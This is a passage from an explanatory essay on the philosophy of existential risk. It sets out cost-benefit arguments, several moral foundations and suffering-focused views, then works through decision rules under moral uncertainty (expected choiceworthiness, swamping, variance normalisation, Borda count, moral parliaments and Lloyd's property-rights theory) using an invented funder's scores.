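About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the test even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley regard their inputs as cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, and with a central estimate of the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

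The weakest input is the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They support it by imagining a large set of worlds that reflects our uncertainty about the real one, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so even this modest-sounding estimate leaves little room for error. If the true figure is 0.01, the package fails, because the benefit is only $65 billion with their cautious inputs and $161 billion with the more generous price and discount rate.

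The pandemic measures have firmer support, and an official can accept the argument for them without any opinion about extinction. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of an equally bad pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Such pandemics have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them to achieve that reduction.

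If the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is cheap for a government that pays $7 million to save a life, but a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $3,200 would be paying 25 times as much. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the donor would still be paying five times as much. The best measures in the package may save lives for much less than the average, so a donor should assess them separately. But the argument that governments spend too little does not show that existential risk should be a donor's first choice.

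### Where the spending stops

On a present-people view, even the top cause keeps its priority only until other uses of money become more cost-effective. Shulman and Thornley illustrate why this may happen quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, and an early-warning system halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point.

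If each extra billion dollars in the hypothetical programme buys half the risk reduction of the billion before it, the first saves lives at $1,250 each, the second at $2,500 and the third at $5,000. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $3,200 should stop after the second billion. On the total view, possible future people can justify spending far more if the danger ends soon.

Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted fully on the total view might pay researchers large salaries to avoid dangerous work, build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions to pay for them. Voters would reject this. They argue that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would already fund the most effective measures. That is plausible, but it depends on their judgement of how fast returns diminish.

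A present-people view also changes which risks and interventions take priority. Refuges designed to let a few people survive and rebuild would save only a small share of those alive today, so they do little on this view. A person-affecting theorist should also rank nuclear war higher among existential risks than a longtermist would. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, so most of the harm from nuclear war would fall on people who are already alive.

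Shulman and Thornley would still let governments pay for refuges if citizens wanted them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think would be enough to build extensive refuges. This approach treats concern for future generations as something citizens may choose to pay for, like preserving a wilderness they will never visit.

### Ord's five foundations

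Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them before their time. Mogensen suggests that extinction seems different because nobody would survive the victims. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that the greatest reason to care about this is the loss of humanity's future, but he also gives reasons that do not depend on it. The EA Forum entry on the ethics of existential risk lists his five "moral foundations":

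- The future: a catastrophe would destroy everything humanity might still achieve.
- The present: it would kill the people alive now, or ruin their lives.
- The past: the statesman Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. A generation that let the partnership end would fail in a duty to those before it.
- Civilisational virtue: humanity as a whole has something like a character, and its neglect of these risks shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom."
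- Cosmic significance: humans may be the only beings in the universe who can respond to reasons, and so the only ones who can understand it or make it more just.

All five favour preventing existential catastrophe, but they do not all rank causes. To a virtue theorist, humanity's neglect of pandemics looks like a serious vice if we judge by prudence, but its treatment of farm animals may look worse if we judge by compassion. She needs an account of which failing matters most before she can tell the funder where to spend the money.

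Cosmic significance also depends on facts about the universe. If rational beings exist elsewhere, human extinction would not leave the universe without any. And if, as MacAskill expects, another capable species would evolve after a pandemic killed every human, this foundation gives less reason to prevent the pandemic than to prevent a disaster that makes the Earth permanently uninhabitable.

*Existential risk as common cause*, an essay on why many worldviews should prioritize existential risk, uses the example of someone who thinks art is the only thing that makes life worth living. She should care about ways the world might end, since nobody can enjoy art after extinction. Similar reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge or almost anything else people value.

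But the argument shows only that survival is necessary for those things. With a million dollars, the art lover could be sure of restoring a collection, or she could lower the risk of extinction by a minute amount. To prefer lowering the risk, she must care a great deal about the art of the far future or expect her money to have an unusually large effect. If her reason is far-future art, her argument still depends on the size of the future. Apparent agreement between theories this different is a reason to check the reasoning behind each.

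### Debts to the past

If everyone alive agreed to end humanity, some plausible views imply that they would wrong nobody, because everyone the decision affects would have consented. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) reply in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that the decision would wrong earlier generations. Many of those people gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

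One way to develop the argument is to treat a sacrifice as creating a kind of trust. Suppose a woman works double shifts for thirty years so that her granddaughter can go to university. If the granddaughter never studies, the grandmother seems to have grounds for complaint, and some people think she would even after her death.

Suppose the granddaughter graduates, enjoys a long career and has no children. It would be strange to say she wasted her grandmother's sacrifice. The case illustrates Finneron-Burns's objection in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice means. The granddaughter has done so if it means achieving what her grandmother hoped for, but if it means producing as much good as possible, she may never be able to stop.

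Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence and that this benefit is important. Without that assumption, a longer line of descendants need not make anyone's sacrifice more worthwhile, so the past-based argument gives only a limited reason to keep humanity going. Someone who accepts the person-affecting view has little reason to grant the assumption.

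Even if we have a duty to past generations, it does not settle the funder's choice. Past generations also made sacrifices to end slavery and control infectious disease, and a health programme continues some of that work. People who died for democracy would also have a complaint against a permanent dictatorship, even though humanity would survive it. The duty therefore gives the funder reasons to prevent several kinds of existential catastrophe, but no way to weigh them against the reasons to prevent malaria.

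### The value of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that people should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. The second reason does not assume that a larger population is better.

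In Parfit's comparison, the 80 million survivors of the 99% war can carry humanity on. On Frick's view, if humanity's survival matters enough, the step from 99% killed to everyone killed is therefore worse than the step from peace to 99% killed, even though it kills far fewer people. This view supports building refuges, which do little for most present people.

What has to survive is less clear. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word in this debate, points to a scenario at the end of Frick's article in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that the previous one existed. Frick says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If so, a disaster that destroyed all records and traditions could be nearly as bad as extinction, and an archive might count as an existential risk project.

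Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction would be bad. In the abstract published by Queen's University, he argues that the utilitarian account cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. A large enough dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. For example, a trillion people with one unit of wellbeing each have more in total than ten billion people with fifty each. If free thought is what matters, a future of contented people who never reason for themselves may be little better than extinction, and permanent political control becomes one of the main risks.

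None of this determines how many lives the funder should give up for a 1 in 10,000 improvement in humanity's chance of survival. A city may spend heavily to save its cathedral and still spend more on its hospitals. Someone who accepts Frick's view could put existential risk first if she gives humanity's value enough weight, but she would have to judge that weight separately.

Toby Handfield thinks the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning they come from particular people's attachments and projects. The people with these reasons will be the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these eventually to favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between partial and impartial reasons. If he is right, people's attachments can justify protecting humanity now without implying that it should last as long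 as possible.

### Objections people could make for themselves

Contractualists judge an act by whether anyone could reasonably object, on their own behalf, to a principle that permits it. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

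On this view, a pandemic that kills everyone is still a terrible wrong, for the same reasons as any other mass killing. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, no one would have an objection. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute an assumption about merely possible people that Finneron-Burns shares with Frick. If they are right, people who never come to exist may also have to count.

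Contractualism can also reverse the arithmetic's ranking. Some contractualists compare objections one person at a time and measure each by the risk that person faces. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bed net lowers a child's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, while the existential risk programme lowers everyone's by 0.01. The child's objection to going without a net is then fifty times as strong as anyone's objection to cancelling the programme. These contractualists would therefore put bed nets first, even though the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

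Other contractualists consider what actually happens to people rather than the chances they faced beforehand. On this view, someone who dies in a pandemic has much the same objection as a child who dies of malaria. If the number of people can break the tie, the comparison again depends on lives and costs. An analyst who gives contractualism some credence has to decide which version she means before she fills in its row.

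### Suffering

Roberts showed that a person can consistently count a child's future misery as a reason not to create the child without counting a child's future happiness as a reason to create one. This asymmetry can make a long future look bad even if most of the people in it are happy.

Take an invented future with 100 billion new people, of whom 99 billion have a wellbeing of +10 and one billion have −10. On the total view, their lives add up to

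99 billion × 10 − 1 billion × 10 = +980 billion.

On a strict asymmetric view, the happy lives add nothing and the miserable lives still count, so the total is −10 billion. The deaths of eight billion present people could outweigh that, but they could hardly outweigh the misery in a future a thousand times larger with the same share of miserable lives. So the size of the future can dominate this calculation too, but it counts against survival.

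Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* that neither the total view nor asymmetric views put an upper limit on the value they can assign to large populations. Someone who is unsure which view is true may therefore be unable to say whether a particular future is better than extinction. Even if she knows every fact about that future, including how many people would be happy and how many miserable, she may not know how to weigh one group against the other.

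Rozendal also points out that if an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, preventing one is good by definition. That leaves open whether to prevent human extinction, because an empty future would be better than one that consists mostly of suffering.

Many suffering-focused views are milder than the strict asymmetry. Suppose a unit of misery counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness. The invented future is then worth 990 − 100 = 890 billion, and survival looks good. Survival would look bad only if misery counted more than 99 times as much as happiness. If 5% of the people were miserable instead of 1%, that threshold would fall to 19 times. A forecast of how common misery will be can therefore matter as much as the moral view.

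Even someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction may have reason to reduce the sources of extinction risk. Rozendal argues that most of these sources can also cause catastrophes that people survive, and that we should expect such catastrophes to make the long-term future worse. To see how this works, give extinction a value of 0, an undisturbed future −10 and a future after a catastrophe −12. If 5% of catastrophes lead to extinction, the average result of a catastrophe is

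0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × −12 = −11.4,

and preventing it is an improvement. If half of them lead to extinction, the average is −6, and prevention makes things worse. With these numbers, prevention is better when fewer than one catastrophe in six leads to extinction. The argument gives more support to preventing nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, than to preventing a disaster that kills everyone or no one. Rozendal develops it for sources other than artificial intelligence.

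Some people reply that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to continue. Rozendal thinks the value of keeping this option is neither clearly positive nor large. A future society that caused great suffering might be exactly the kind that would not choose to stop.

For these reasons, a suffering-focused analyst may prioritize reducing the risk of very bad futures over increasing the chance of survival. She might try to prevent a cruel permanent dictatorship, or the spread of factory farming to other planets. If she doubts that anyone can influence such distant events, she may first fund work that helps the animals now on farms.

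She need not welcome extinction, let alone try to cause it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes pro-extinctionist views from two others. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On further-loss views, something more is lost. A person can think an empty world would be better and still condemn every violent way of reaching it. Violent extinction would kill billions of people against their will, and a failed attempt could leave survivors in the kind of future she fears most.

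### Verdicts by view

| View | Is reducing existential risk good to do? | Which risks does it pick out? | Should it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, if the future is good on balance | Extinction and other permanent losses | Yes, if the danger ends soon and work on it is effective |
| Present people only | Yes | Disasters in the next few decades that kill billions, including those humanity would survive | Only while it saves years of life more cheaply than health work, which takes a reduction of about 0.004 points per $1 billion |
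| Government cost-benefit analysis | Yes, if the measures work about as well as Shulman and Thornley expect | Pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence | No general ranking; each measure must be worth its cost |
| Contractualism | Yes, where people would die or suffer | Violent or painful catastrophes | Probably not, if the strongest individual objection decides |
| Duties to the past | Yes, if sacrifices create such duties | Extinction, and the loss of what earlier people fought for | Unsettled |
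| Value of humanity itself | Yes | Extinction and the loss of shared history, with a strong case for refuges | Possibly, depending on how much weight humanity's value has against present lives |
| Civilisational virtue | Yes | Risks that a prudent society would not neglect | Unsettled, since other failings may be worse |
| Cosmic significance | Yes, especially if humans are the only rational beings | The end of all rational life from Earth | Possibly, if no other species could take humanity's place |
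| Mild suffering-focused view | Usually, if misery is rare enough | Extinction and lasting misery | Depends on how common misery will be |
| Strict asymmetric view | Uncertain for extinction; yes for catastrophes that would leave a worse world | Permanent cruelty and other very bad futures | Ensuring survival does not; preventing very bad futures may |

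## Combining the conditional judgements

A funder who takes several moral views seriously still has to make one decision. These are the invented funder's scores again, with each row in its own units.

| Moral view | Credence | Existential risk programme | Health programme | Farm animal programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-inclusive | 0.30 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Present-people | 0.45 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
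| Animal-inclusive | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning a table like this into a choice. Applied to these numbers, the rules disagree.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory in which one has the highest credence. The funder's credence is highest in the present-people view, at 0.45, so under this rule the health programme gets the grant. The rule fits the ordinary idea that people should act on what they believe, and it doesn't require comparing one row with another.

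However, the funder thinks the present-people view is more likely to be false than true. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) imagine someone who has only 10% credence in her favourite theory. My Favourite Theory may lead her to choose an option she is 90% sure is much worse than another. It also gives her no reason to find out what the other theories imply.

The result also depends on how the funder counts theories. If she splits the present-people view into two versions with credences of 0.25 and 0.20, the future-inclusive view becomes the favourite and existential risk gets the grant, although she is just as confident that health is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Johan Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, has given it up. He found that someone who follows it can make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another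 available series, according to every theory she takes seriously.

Choosing the option that is most likely to be best is one way to avoid the counting problem, but the choice between two programmes can then depend on a third that was never going to get the grant. Health has a 0.45 chance of being best however the funder divides the present-people view. If the farm animal programme closes, existential risk's chance of being best rises to 0.55, because on the animal-inclusive view it is better than health by 2 to 1. Under this rule, the funder should then switch from health to existential risk.

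Both rules also leave out how much is at stake. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a case with two theories, one with a 51% chance of being right and the other with a 49% chance. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, option B scores 9 on both, and option C scores −10 and 10. Both rules select A, which has a 49% chance of being terrible, even though B is almost as good as the best option on each theory.

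### Averaging the scores

If the scores share a scale, the decision-maker can multiply each score by her credence in the theory and add up the results. This gives an option's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ_i P(T_i) × CW_i(A),

where P(T_i) is her credence in theory i and CW_i(A) is the score of option A on that theory. In Lloyd's case, A gets 0.2, B gets 9 and C gets −0.2, so she chooses B. If the funder takes the raw scores at face value, the results are:

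- Existential risk: 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 301.4.
- Health: 0.30 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75.
- Farm animals: 0.30 × 5 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.0.

Existential risk scores almost 40 times as high. MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness when theories have comparable scores, arguing that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts. Someone who thinks a crash is unlikely still wears a seatbelt, because a crash would be so much worse than the discomfort. Nicholas Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the moral version with a lottery winner. She has 60% credence in a view on which helping her family is slightly better than giving to a malaria charity, by 60 to 40, and 40% credence in a view on which the charity is better by 1,000 to 10.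 The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family, so she should give to the charity.

Lloyd doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty are so alike. Someone who bets on hundreds of rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to roughly even out, which is one reason to maximise expected value. But if a moral theory such as the future-inclusive view is false, it is false for every grant the funder makes, so the errors will not even out. This removes one argument for averaging, although people also use expected value for gambles they will face only once.

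### Swamping

Almost all of existential risk's 301.4 comes from one cell of the table. If we replace the 1,000 with x, existential risk stays ahead of health as long as

0.30x + 1.4 > 7.75,

so x can fall to about 21 before the ranking changes. The funder's credence can also fall a long way. If the other two views keep their relative sizes, existential risk comes first whenever the credence in the future-inclusive view is above about 0.5%. This is swamping, in which a theory with low credence settles the verdict because it claims enormous stakes. Makins points out that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are the same feature, so nobody can have all of one and none of the other.

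At a credence of 0.30, the result isn't obviously absurd. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that a building is full of people will not demolish it, however useful the site would be. The result is harder to accept at much smaller credences. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, the philosopher Calvin Baker (2024) describes a decision-maker who has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory, which scores one option 10 and the other 5, and 0.001% credence in a fanatical theory, which scores them 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so she must choose the second option, even though she is 99.999% sure it is wrong.

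The obvious reply, ignoring very small credences, requires an arbitrary cut-off, and someone could bring a theory below it by splitting the theory into enough versions. Baker argues that people also don't know enough to dismiss such theories as false, in the way they may dismiss a mugger who promises them astronomical rewards. Nobody knows, for example, that every absolute prohibition on killing is mistaken, and a natural reading of such a prohibition makes breaking it infinitely bad. Infinite scores cause a further problem, because if an option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

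Another reply is to limit how much any score can count. Baker tests this by replacing each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which hardly changes small scores but never exceeds 100. In his example, the million becomes 100 and the moderate theory wins. In the funder's table, the 1,000 also becomes 100, but existential risk still wins by about 31 to 8. The limit would have to fall to about 19 to put health first, and that figure seems hard to justify except by a wish for a different answer.

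Limits also hide real differences in what is at stake. Suppose one option scores 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49 and nothing on a rival theory with a credence of 0.51, while another option scores 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first. With a limit of 100, the stakes look equal on both theories, and the second option wins by 51 to 49. Baker thinks most people would choose the first option.

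He does not claim to have refuted averaging, since its defenders could accept the fanatical results. But they would then have to make the search for high-stakes theories a top priority, and he expects this search would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

### Large populations

Greaves and Ord argue that swamping is likely to be systematic in population ethics. They consider someone who has some credence in the total view and the rest in rival views, such as the average view, which ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If she maximises expected value and the populations at stake are large enough, she will rank certain important options as the total view does, however low her credence in it.

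An invented policy shows why. It makes each of eight billion present people better off by one unit but raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each present person who dies loses 50 units. If only present people count, the policy is worth

8 billion − 0.01 × 8 billion × 50 = 4 billion units.

On the total view, extinction would also prevent N future lives worth 50 units each, so the policy costs a further 0.01 × 50 × N, or 0.5N. If the decision-maker gives the total view a credence of c and the present-people view the rest, and a unit of wellbeing counts equally on both, the policy's expected value is

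4 billion − 0.5cN,

which is negative when c is above 8 billion divided by N. With a trillion future people, a credence of 0.8% in the total view is enough to reject the policy. With the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom imagined, less than one in a million is enough. The present-people view cannot keep up, because its stakes stay the same as N grows.

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when someone considers adding one extra person to the world, and when people alive now could make sacrifices to found civilisations on other planets. Their rough calculations suggest that realistic populations may well be large enough for the total view to prevail, but this depends on how risk changes over time. If the danger never ends and a decision-maker expects only 40 billion more people, she needs more than 20% credence in the total view before she rejects the policy.

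The view that prevails may be a close relative of the total view, such as a critical-level view, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level. Views on which only misery counts can also prevail, because their stakes grow with the population too. In the earlier example of 100 billion future people, survival was worth +980 billion on the total view and −10 billion on a strict asymmetric view. If a unit of misery is equally bad on both, the asymmetric view needs 98 times as much credence as the total view to prevail, or less if more of those people are miserable.

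Some readers will reject both the total view and averaging, and treat this result as a further reason to reject averaging. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction. Their argument also doesn't cover theories that only rank outcomes or that treat some outcomes as incomparable, so someone with substantial credence in such theories can't simply apply the result to her own beliefs.

### Comparing units between theories

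The figure of 301.4 also treats the units in the three rows as equal, although each row has its own. Greaves and Ord show what can go wrong with a small example. Population A has four people with an average wellbeing of 50, so its total is 200. Population B has sixteen people with an average of 25 and a total of 400. With half her credence in each of the average and total views, a person might calculate that B is better by

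½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5.

But she could represent the average view equally well with scores of 50 million and 25 million, and A would then win easily.

The funder faces the same difficulty. Multiplying the present-people row by 1,000 gives health an expected score of about 4,503 and existential risk about 1,201. Any multiplier above about 83 puts health first. The funder therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake according to two theories, before averaging.

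All three views count people alive now, so the funder could decide that helping them is worth the same on each. The health programme scores 10 on the first two views but only 1 on the animal-inclusive view, so the funder would multiply that view's scores by ten, giving existential risk 20, health 10 and farm animals 100. The overall scores are then 305.9 for existential risk, 26.5 for farm animals and 10 for health. Existential risk still comes first, but farm animals now rank above health. The rescaling also reveals an oddity in the table, because existential risk now scores 20 on the animal-inclusive view and 2 on the present-people view, which makes sense only if a catastrophe would do nine times as much harm to animals as to people.

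Lloyd disputes even this kind of comparison. Someone who thinks that only humans matter might care more about each human than someone who thinks animals matter too, and he sees no principled way to decide whether they do. For the average and total views, he considers a proposal that a unit of average happiness on one is worth a unit of total happiness on the other. Suppose the world's population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness falls by half. If the average starts at one unit, it falls by 0.5 while the total rises by 6 billion, so the change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view. Lloyd finds this implausible. He concludes that such comparisons are probably impossible, but even if some theories lack a common unit, others may share one. The funder's first two rows differ mainly over whose wellbeing counts, so they are better candidates for comparison than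 the average and total views.

MacAskill and colleagues propose instead that choiceworthiness has a universal scale, on which each theory places options. This would make comparisons between theories meaningful, but it makes swamping harder to avoid, because for every theory there would be another with the same rankings and a million times the stakes. Baker argues that we have little basis for ruling out these amplified theories, since they agree with the originals about every case and give the same explanations.

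Makins proposes that the decision-maker ask, for each moral theory, how much she would want each option if that theory were true. The scores all measure her own desires, so they share a scale. But an analyst who has spent six years on one cause may have desires that already favour it, and the method would carry that bias into the result.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Another response is to rescale the rows so that theories with the same credence have the same influence. Ted Lockhart, who wrote one of the first books on moral uncertainty, proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. Setting the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 produces this table:

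| Moral view | Credence | Existential risk programme | Health programme | Farm animal programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-inclusive | 0.30 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Present-people | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal-inclusive | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Health now ranks first by a small margin. The future-inclusive view can no longer decide the ranking through the size of its scores alone, because existential risk would still score 1 in the top row even if its raw score rose from 1,000 to a billion.

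MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, which measures the spread of all the scores, not only the gap between the highest and lowest. The funder subtracts the row's average from each score, then divides by the row's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The top row becomes 1.41, −0.70 and −0.71, the present-people row −0.46, 1.39 and −0.93, and the animal-inclusive row −0.58, −0.83 and 1.41. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.21 for health, 0.07 for existential risk and −0.28 for farm animals.

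Both methods protect the funder from swamping by discarding information about stakes. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what rich people owe the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion that teaches people to take it easy. Surely she should give more weight to helping the poor than to relaxing. But if she rescales the two views, they count equally in deciding how she spends her time.

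The results also depend on which options the funder lists. Suppose the funder adds a ban on cheap meat, which does as much for animals as the farm animal programme but makes food more expensive for poor people. The ban scores 5 on the future-inclusive view, −5 on the present-people view and 10 on the animal-inclusive view. Nobody has any reason to choose it over the farm animal programme, but it widens the range in the present-people row from 10 to 15. Existential risk's rescaled score in that row therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.47, which brings its total to 0.54, while health's total stays at 0.45. Adding the ban also puts existential risk first when the funder equalises variance.

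The funder could avoid this by rescaling over every possible option instead of just those on the list. But the total view has no best or worst possible option, because there can always be more people, so the range has no limits. The variance of infinitely many options depends on how much weight each one gets, and nobody has found a principled way to set those weights.

### Ranks and votes

To include theories that only put options in order, the funder can borrow a method from elections, the Borda count, which awards points for rank. With three options, the best gets 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. Weighted by credence, the totals are:

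- Existential risk: 0.30 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.3.
- Health: 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.2.
- Farm animals: 0.30 × 0 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Existential risk wins again, this time because it ranks second on both views that do not put it first, while health ranks last on the animal-inclusive view. Health is last there by only one unit, scoring 1 against 2 for existential risk. If it scored slightly higher than existential risk on that view, health would win overall by 1.45 to 1.05. The Borda count uses only rankings, so it treats this one-unit gap as equal in importance to the gap of 990 in the top row.

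This result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the funder adds a second health programme that is slightly worse than the first on every view, with scores of 9, 9 and 0.9. The points now run from 3 to 0, and the original health programme beats existential risk by 2.2 to 1.85. A health organisation could therefore improve its chances by also submitting a weaker version of its proposal.

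Another way to reward broad acceptability is to choose the option whose lowest score across the theories is highest. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to combine worldviews, describes this maximin rule as a form of moral risk aversion. In the funder's rescaled table, the lowest score is 0.11 for existential risk and 0 for each of the other two programmes, so existential risk wins. But the rule ignores credences, so a theory the funder finds barely believable can rule out any option it scores low enough.

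### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. He presented this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. The outcome depends heavily on the parliament's voting procedure.

In the funder's parliament of 100 delegates, 30 might represent the future-inclusive view, 45 the present-people view and 25 the animal-inclusive view. If each delegate votes for their favourite programme and the largest group wins, health gets the grant. But the animal-inclusive delegates can see that they will lose, and if they switch to existential risk, which they prefer to health, it wins by 55 to 45. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's probability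 of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates make no deal, existential risk then has a 30% chance of getting the grant, health 45% and farm animals 25%.

Bargaining models represent moral theories as parties that negotiate instead of voting. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply John Nash's standard solution, which measures each party's gain relative to what would happen if they failed to agree. The solution raises each gain to the power of the credence in that party's theory, then selects the option with the largest product. Because imaginary negotiators have no real alternative to agreement, the modeller has to invent one, and this choice can affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred averaging in the 2019 draft, but in the published version they treat the choice between bargaining and one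 version of averaging as an open question.

### Lloyd's property-rights theory

Lloyd starts with the example of a donor who has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and 40% in a theory on which it should go to future generations. Each theory ranks the other's charities second. Many people would tell her to split the money 60/40, but few of the usual rules give that answer.

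My Favourite Theory gives everything to health. So does averaging, in Lloyd's example. Suppose that a dollar does five times as much good at a theory's preferred charity as at the other. If h is the percentage that goes to health, expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

which is highest when h is 100. Nash bargaining can lead to the 60/40 split, but only under certain assumptions. If failure to agree would mean a lottery weighted by credence, and the health theory is averse to risk, its representative may accept only about half the money to avoid the chance of getting none. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

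He proposes that the donor imagine an agent for each theory, who owns a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares or trade with one another. Michael Plant explores a similar model in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). In Lloyd's example, the agents have no reason to trade, so 60% goes to health and 40% to future generations. If the funder's grant were divisible, existential risk would get 30%, health 45% and farm animals 25%. No two agents could both gain by trading, because on these scores no compromise is better for both.

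In other cases trade helps. Suppose two agents represent theories with equal credence, and each controls half of 100 units of money to spend on X, Y and Z. One values a unit spent on each at 10, 9 and −10, and the other at −10, 9 and 10. If each agent spends its 50 units on its favourite, both end up with 0. If they agree to spend everything on Y, both get 900. Agents can also trade over time, giving up influence over a decision that matters little to them in return for more influence over a later one that matters a lot.

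The grant in the original example cannot be divided. Lloyd proposes a lottery for such cases, in which each agent's chance of choosing equals the credence in its theory, unless the agents first agree on something else. Under the lottery, the funder would have a 25% chance of supporting farm animals, a programme that no other rule considered here ranks first. Some people will find it strange to leave an important decision to chance, although the same could be said of proportional chances voting.

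The shares also don't depend on how much is at stake. Existential risk gets 30% whether its score on the future-inclusive view is 1,000 or a billion. If the raw scores are comparable, the proportional split has an expected choiceworthiness of about 95, less than a third of the 301.4 from giving existential risk the whole grant. Lloyd avoids this objection by denying that theories can be compared in this way. Someone who thinks some comparisons are possible has less reason to accept the split, and may suspect that 60/40 seems fair in his example partly because both theories appear to have the same amount at stake.

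### Uncertainty about the rule

The funder may be unsure both which moral view is true and which rule to use. If moral uncertainty requires a rule, uncertainty about rules seems to require a higher rule, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of finding rules for moral uncertainty. He holds that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whether or not they know them. Greaves and Ord find this view singularly unhelpful to anyone who has to decide, but that doesn't show it is false.

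Dividing credence between rules for combining the scores doesn't remove the original problems. Suppose the funder gives half her credence to averaging the raw scores and half to rescaling each row from 0 to 1. Averaging the totals from the two rules gives existential risk about 151 and health about 4. The raw-score rule dominates the result only because its numbers are larger, and nobody has shown that the two sets of numbers share a unit.

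The encyclopedia describes two replies to Weatherson. Andrew Sepielli argues that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be better than accounting for less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rankings given by different rules converge as one moves up the levels, so a person may become certain which option is best while still unsure which rule is right. Trammell's result would help a funder whose beliefs meet those assumptions, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs do.

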